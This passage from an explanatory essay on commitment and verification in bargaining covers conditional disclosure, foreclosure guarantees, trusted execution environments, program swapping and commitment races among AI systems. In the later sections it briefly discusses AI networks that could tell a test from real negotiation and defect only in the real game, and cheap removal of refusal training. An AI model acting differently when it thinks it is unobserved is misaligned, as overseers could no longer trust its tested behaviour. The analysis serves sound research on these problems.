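Sometimes the opponent needs to know a private fact about the committer, such as the strength of its army. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which a country would gain by proving its strength but would lose too much by doing so unconditionally.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 or 0.2. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong. An offer of 0.6 would avoid war in either case and leave country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 would leave it with 0.8 if the army is weak and an expected 0.2 from war if the army is strong,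 for an average of 0.44. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and country 2 fights if its army is strong.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to see that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.6 but still attack the weak point. If the attack reduces country 2's payoff by 0.15, country 2 ends up with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

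DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to make a fair offer and not to exploit the weak point. Suppose country 1 commits to offering country 2 a share equal to country 2's true chance of winning, either 0.7 or 0.3, if country 2 discloses, and 0.2 otherwise. Country 2 gains 0.1 by disclosing, whichever chance it has. Country 1's average payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.46, and the countries avoid war.

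Country 2 needs the device only when it cannot reveal its strength without also revealing its weak point. If it could reveal its strength alone, a strong country would do so, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. Country 1's commitment must also be readable before the inspectors arrive, so the device cannot create trust where neither side can verify anything.

### Raising the cost of an option or removing it

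Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals from foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. Most of the devices above work through costs, but discarding a steering wheel is a foreclosure guarantee.

Suppose a restrained United States would gain 5 by persuading its rivals not to attack, while an aggressive one would gain 15 because it also plans to exploit its advantage later. The aggressive government would be willing to match whatever the restrained one spent on reassurance, so rivals can't tell them apart by their spending. A penalty for breaking a promise not to exploit the advantage works only if it exceeds the 10 that the aggressive government hopes to gain by doing so. Rivals also have to worry about later governments with different aims. If the option to exploit the advantage no longer exists, they don't need to know what any government wants.

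One possible guarantee is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Another is an AI system that reliably refuses to help threaten another country's survival, though Patell and Guest stress that nobody yet knows how to build one. Rivals would also have to confirm that every known system had the restriction and that no unknown system existed, which could require them to track much of the computing power in the United States. Even an AI system that refused to design weapons might produce research that people could turn into weapons.

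A complete guarantee may be unnecessary if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it, and a 75% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk of abuse is 30%. If the rival would attack only at a risk above 20%, the United States needs only to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 75% to below 50%. Several imperfect measures together might do that.

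### What disclosure leaves uncertain

Whatever makes a commitment readable may also help an enemy defeat it. The country with the weak point is one example, and governments have the same reason to hide the workings of their launch systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the problem could be severe for a neural network, since its owner may be unable to reveal one part without exposing everything else.

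Partial disclosure is safer in this respect, but it can leave a committer worse off than complete secrecy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows this with two competing firms. If the rival sees the leading firm's exact output, the leader produces 1 unit and earns 0.4. If the rival sees nothing, the leader earns 0.12. Suppose instead that a mediator tells the rival only whether the leader's output is above 1/8 of a unit and no more than 1/3. If the answer is no, the rival may assume that the leader is producing 1/8, and expand. The leader's best choice outside the range would then be 1/8, as the rival assumed. To avoid this, the leader produces 1/3 and earns only 0.08. This is one of two equilibria, so the loss is not certain.

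Disclosing a program in full is useless if a different program runs. Tennenholtz's players avoid this problem because the shared computer runs the programs they submitted. Without a shared computer, a bargainer could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that can prove to outsiders which code is running inside it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that this works even if the computer's owner is dishonest, but that researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The proof covers only the code inside the chip, so an opponent would still need to know that the chip controls the outcome and that its owner cannot act through another machine.

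A committer might also replace the program after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap her program for one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she likes, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperative program would swap in a lookalike that defects and get 3 instead of 2. Both players can foresee this, so both defect. The theorem requires every such swap to be undetectable, and partial information can still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation. For AI systems, Patell and Guest say that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Inspectors would therefore have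 to keep checking that nobody had altered the model.

A trained neural network can remain unreadable even after its owner discloses all of it. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical parameters, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a program will do. The opponent can test the network instead, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests reveal only how it behaves on the inputs tried. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the network cannot distinguish a test from the real negotiation. Simulation-based programs such as Oesterheld's have the same weakness, since a program that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the actual game.

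### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that if all these problems were solved, bargainers would have a reason to commit as early as possible. If an opponent gives way to any commitment he learns of and believes, whoever commits first gets the better deal. By "first", Kokotajlo means before taking account of the other party's commitment, not necessarily earlier in time.

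The danger is that the parties commit before thinking carefully. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In one example, two such systems each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses Nash's bargaining solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

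Even when the two definitions give similar splits, commitments to them can be incompatible. In the earlier example where B's satisfaction equals the square root of his share, Nash's solution gives A 0.67 of the pie, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 0.38. If each side has irrevocably committed to the definition that favours it, their demands add up to 1.05, so they lose the whole pie.

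One reply is that a sensible opponent would not reward the race. Suppose he considers 6 of 12 euros fair and the committer demands 9. He can accept with a probability just under two thirds, so that she expects slightly less than the 6 she would have got by asking for a fair share. This rule also limits the damage from honest disagreements about what is fair. If B in the last example had used it against A's demand for 0.67, instead of having a fixed demand, he would have refused only about 7% of the time.

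However, the opponent loses money by following this rule. When the committer demands 9 euros, he averages 2 euros by sometimes refusing, but would get 3 by always accepting. Refusing therefore makes sense only if it discourages such demands, so the committer has to know his rule before she chooses hers. If she commits without considering it, his rule only makes a third of the deals fail. Kokotajlo accepts that a capable AI system might reason its way out of the race, but doubts that we can count on the first ones to do so.

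In everyday bargaining, people also resist threats because giving in would invite more of them. Kokotajlo agrees that this incentive usually outweighs the advantage of committing first, but thinks it might not when the stakes are very high or the parties don't expect to meet again. If everyone knows that a party can't be reached or won't look at others' commitments, the others have no reason to race to commit before it does.

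Conditional commitments are another option, since two programs that respond to each other need not have a first mover. But such programs can support many different divisions, and each party would like to submit the one that favours it. If A's program requires 60% for A and B's requires 60% for B, the programs conflict just as plain demands would. An obvious meeting point, such as the equal split in the Jena experiment, can prevent this, but parties who value things differently may not have one.

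A further proposal is a compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and becoming bound by it. During the delay, each side could study the other's commitment and withdraw its own if the two were incompatible. This would prevent accidental clashes between parties that accept the rule. However, a party could still ignore the rule and bind itself at once, leaving the others to decide whether to give way.
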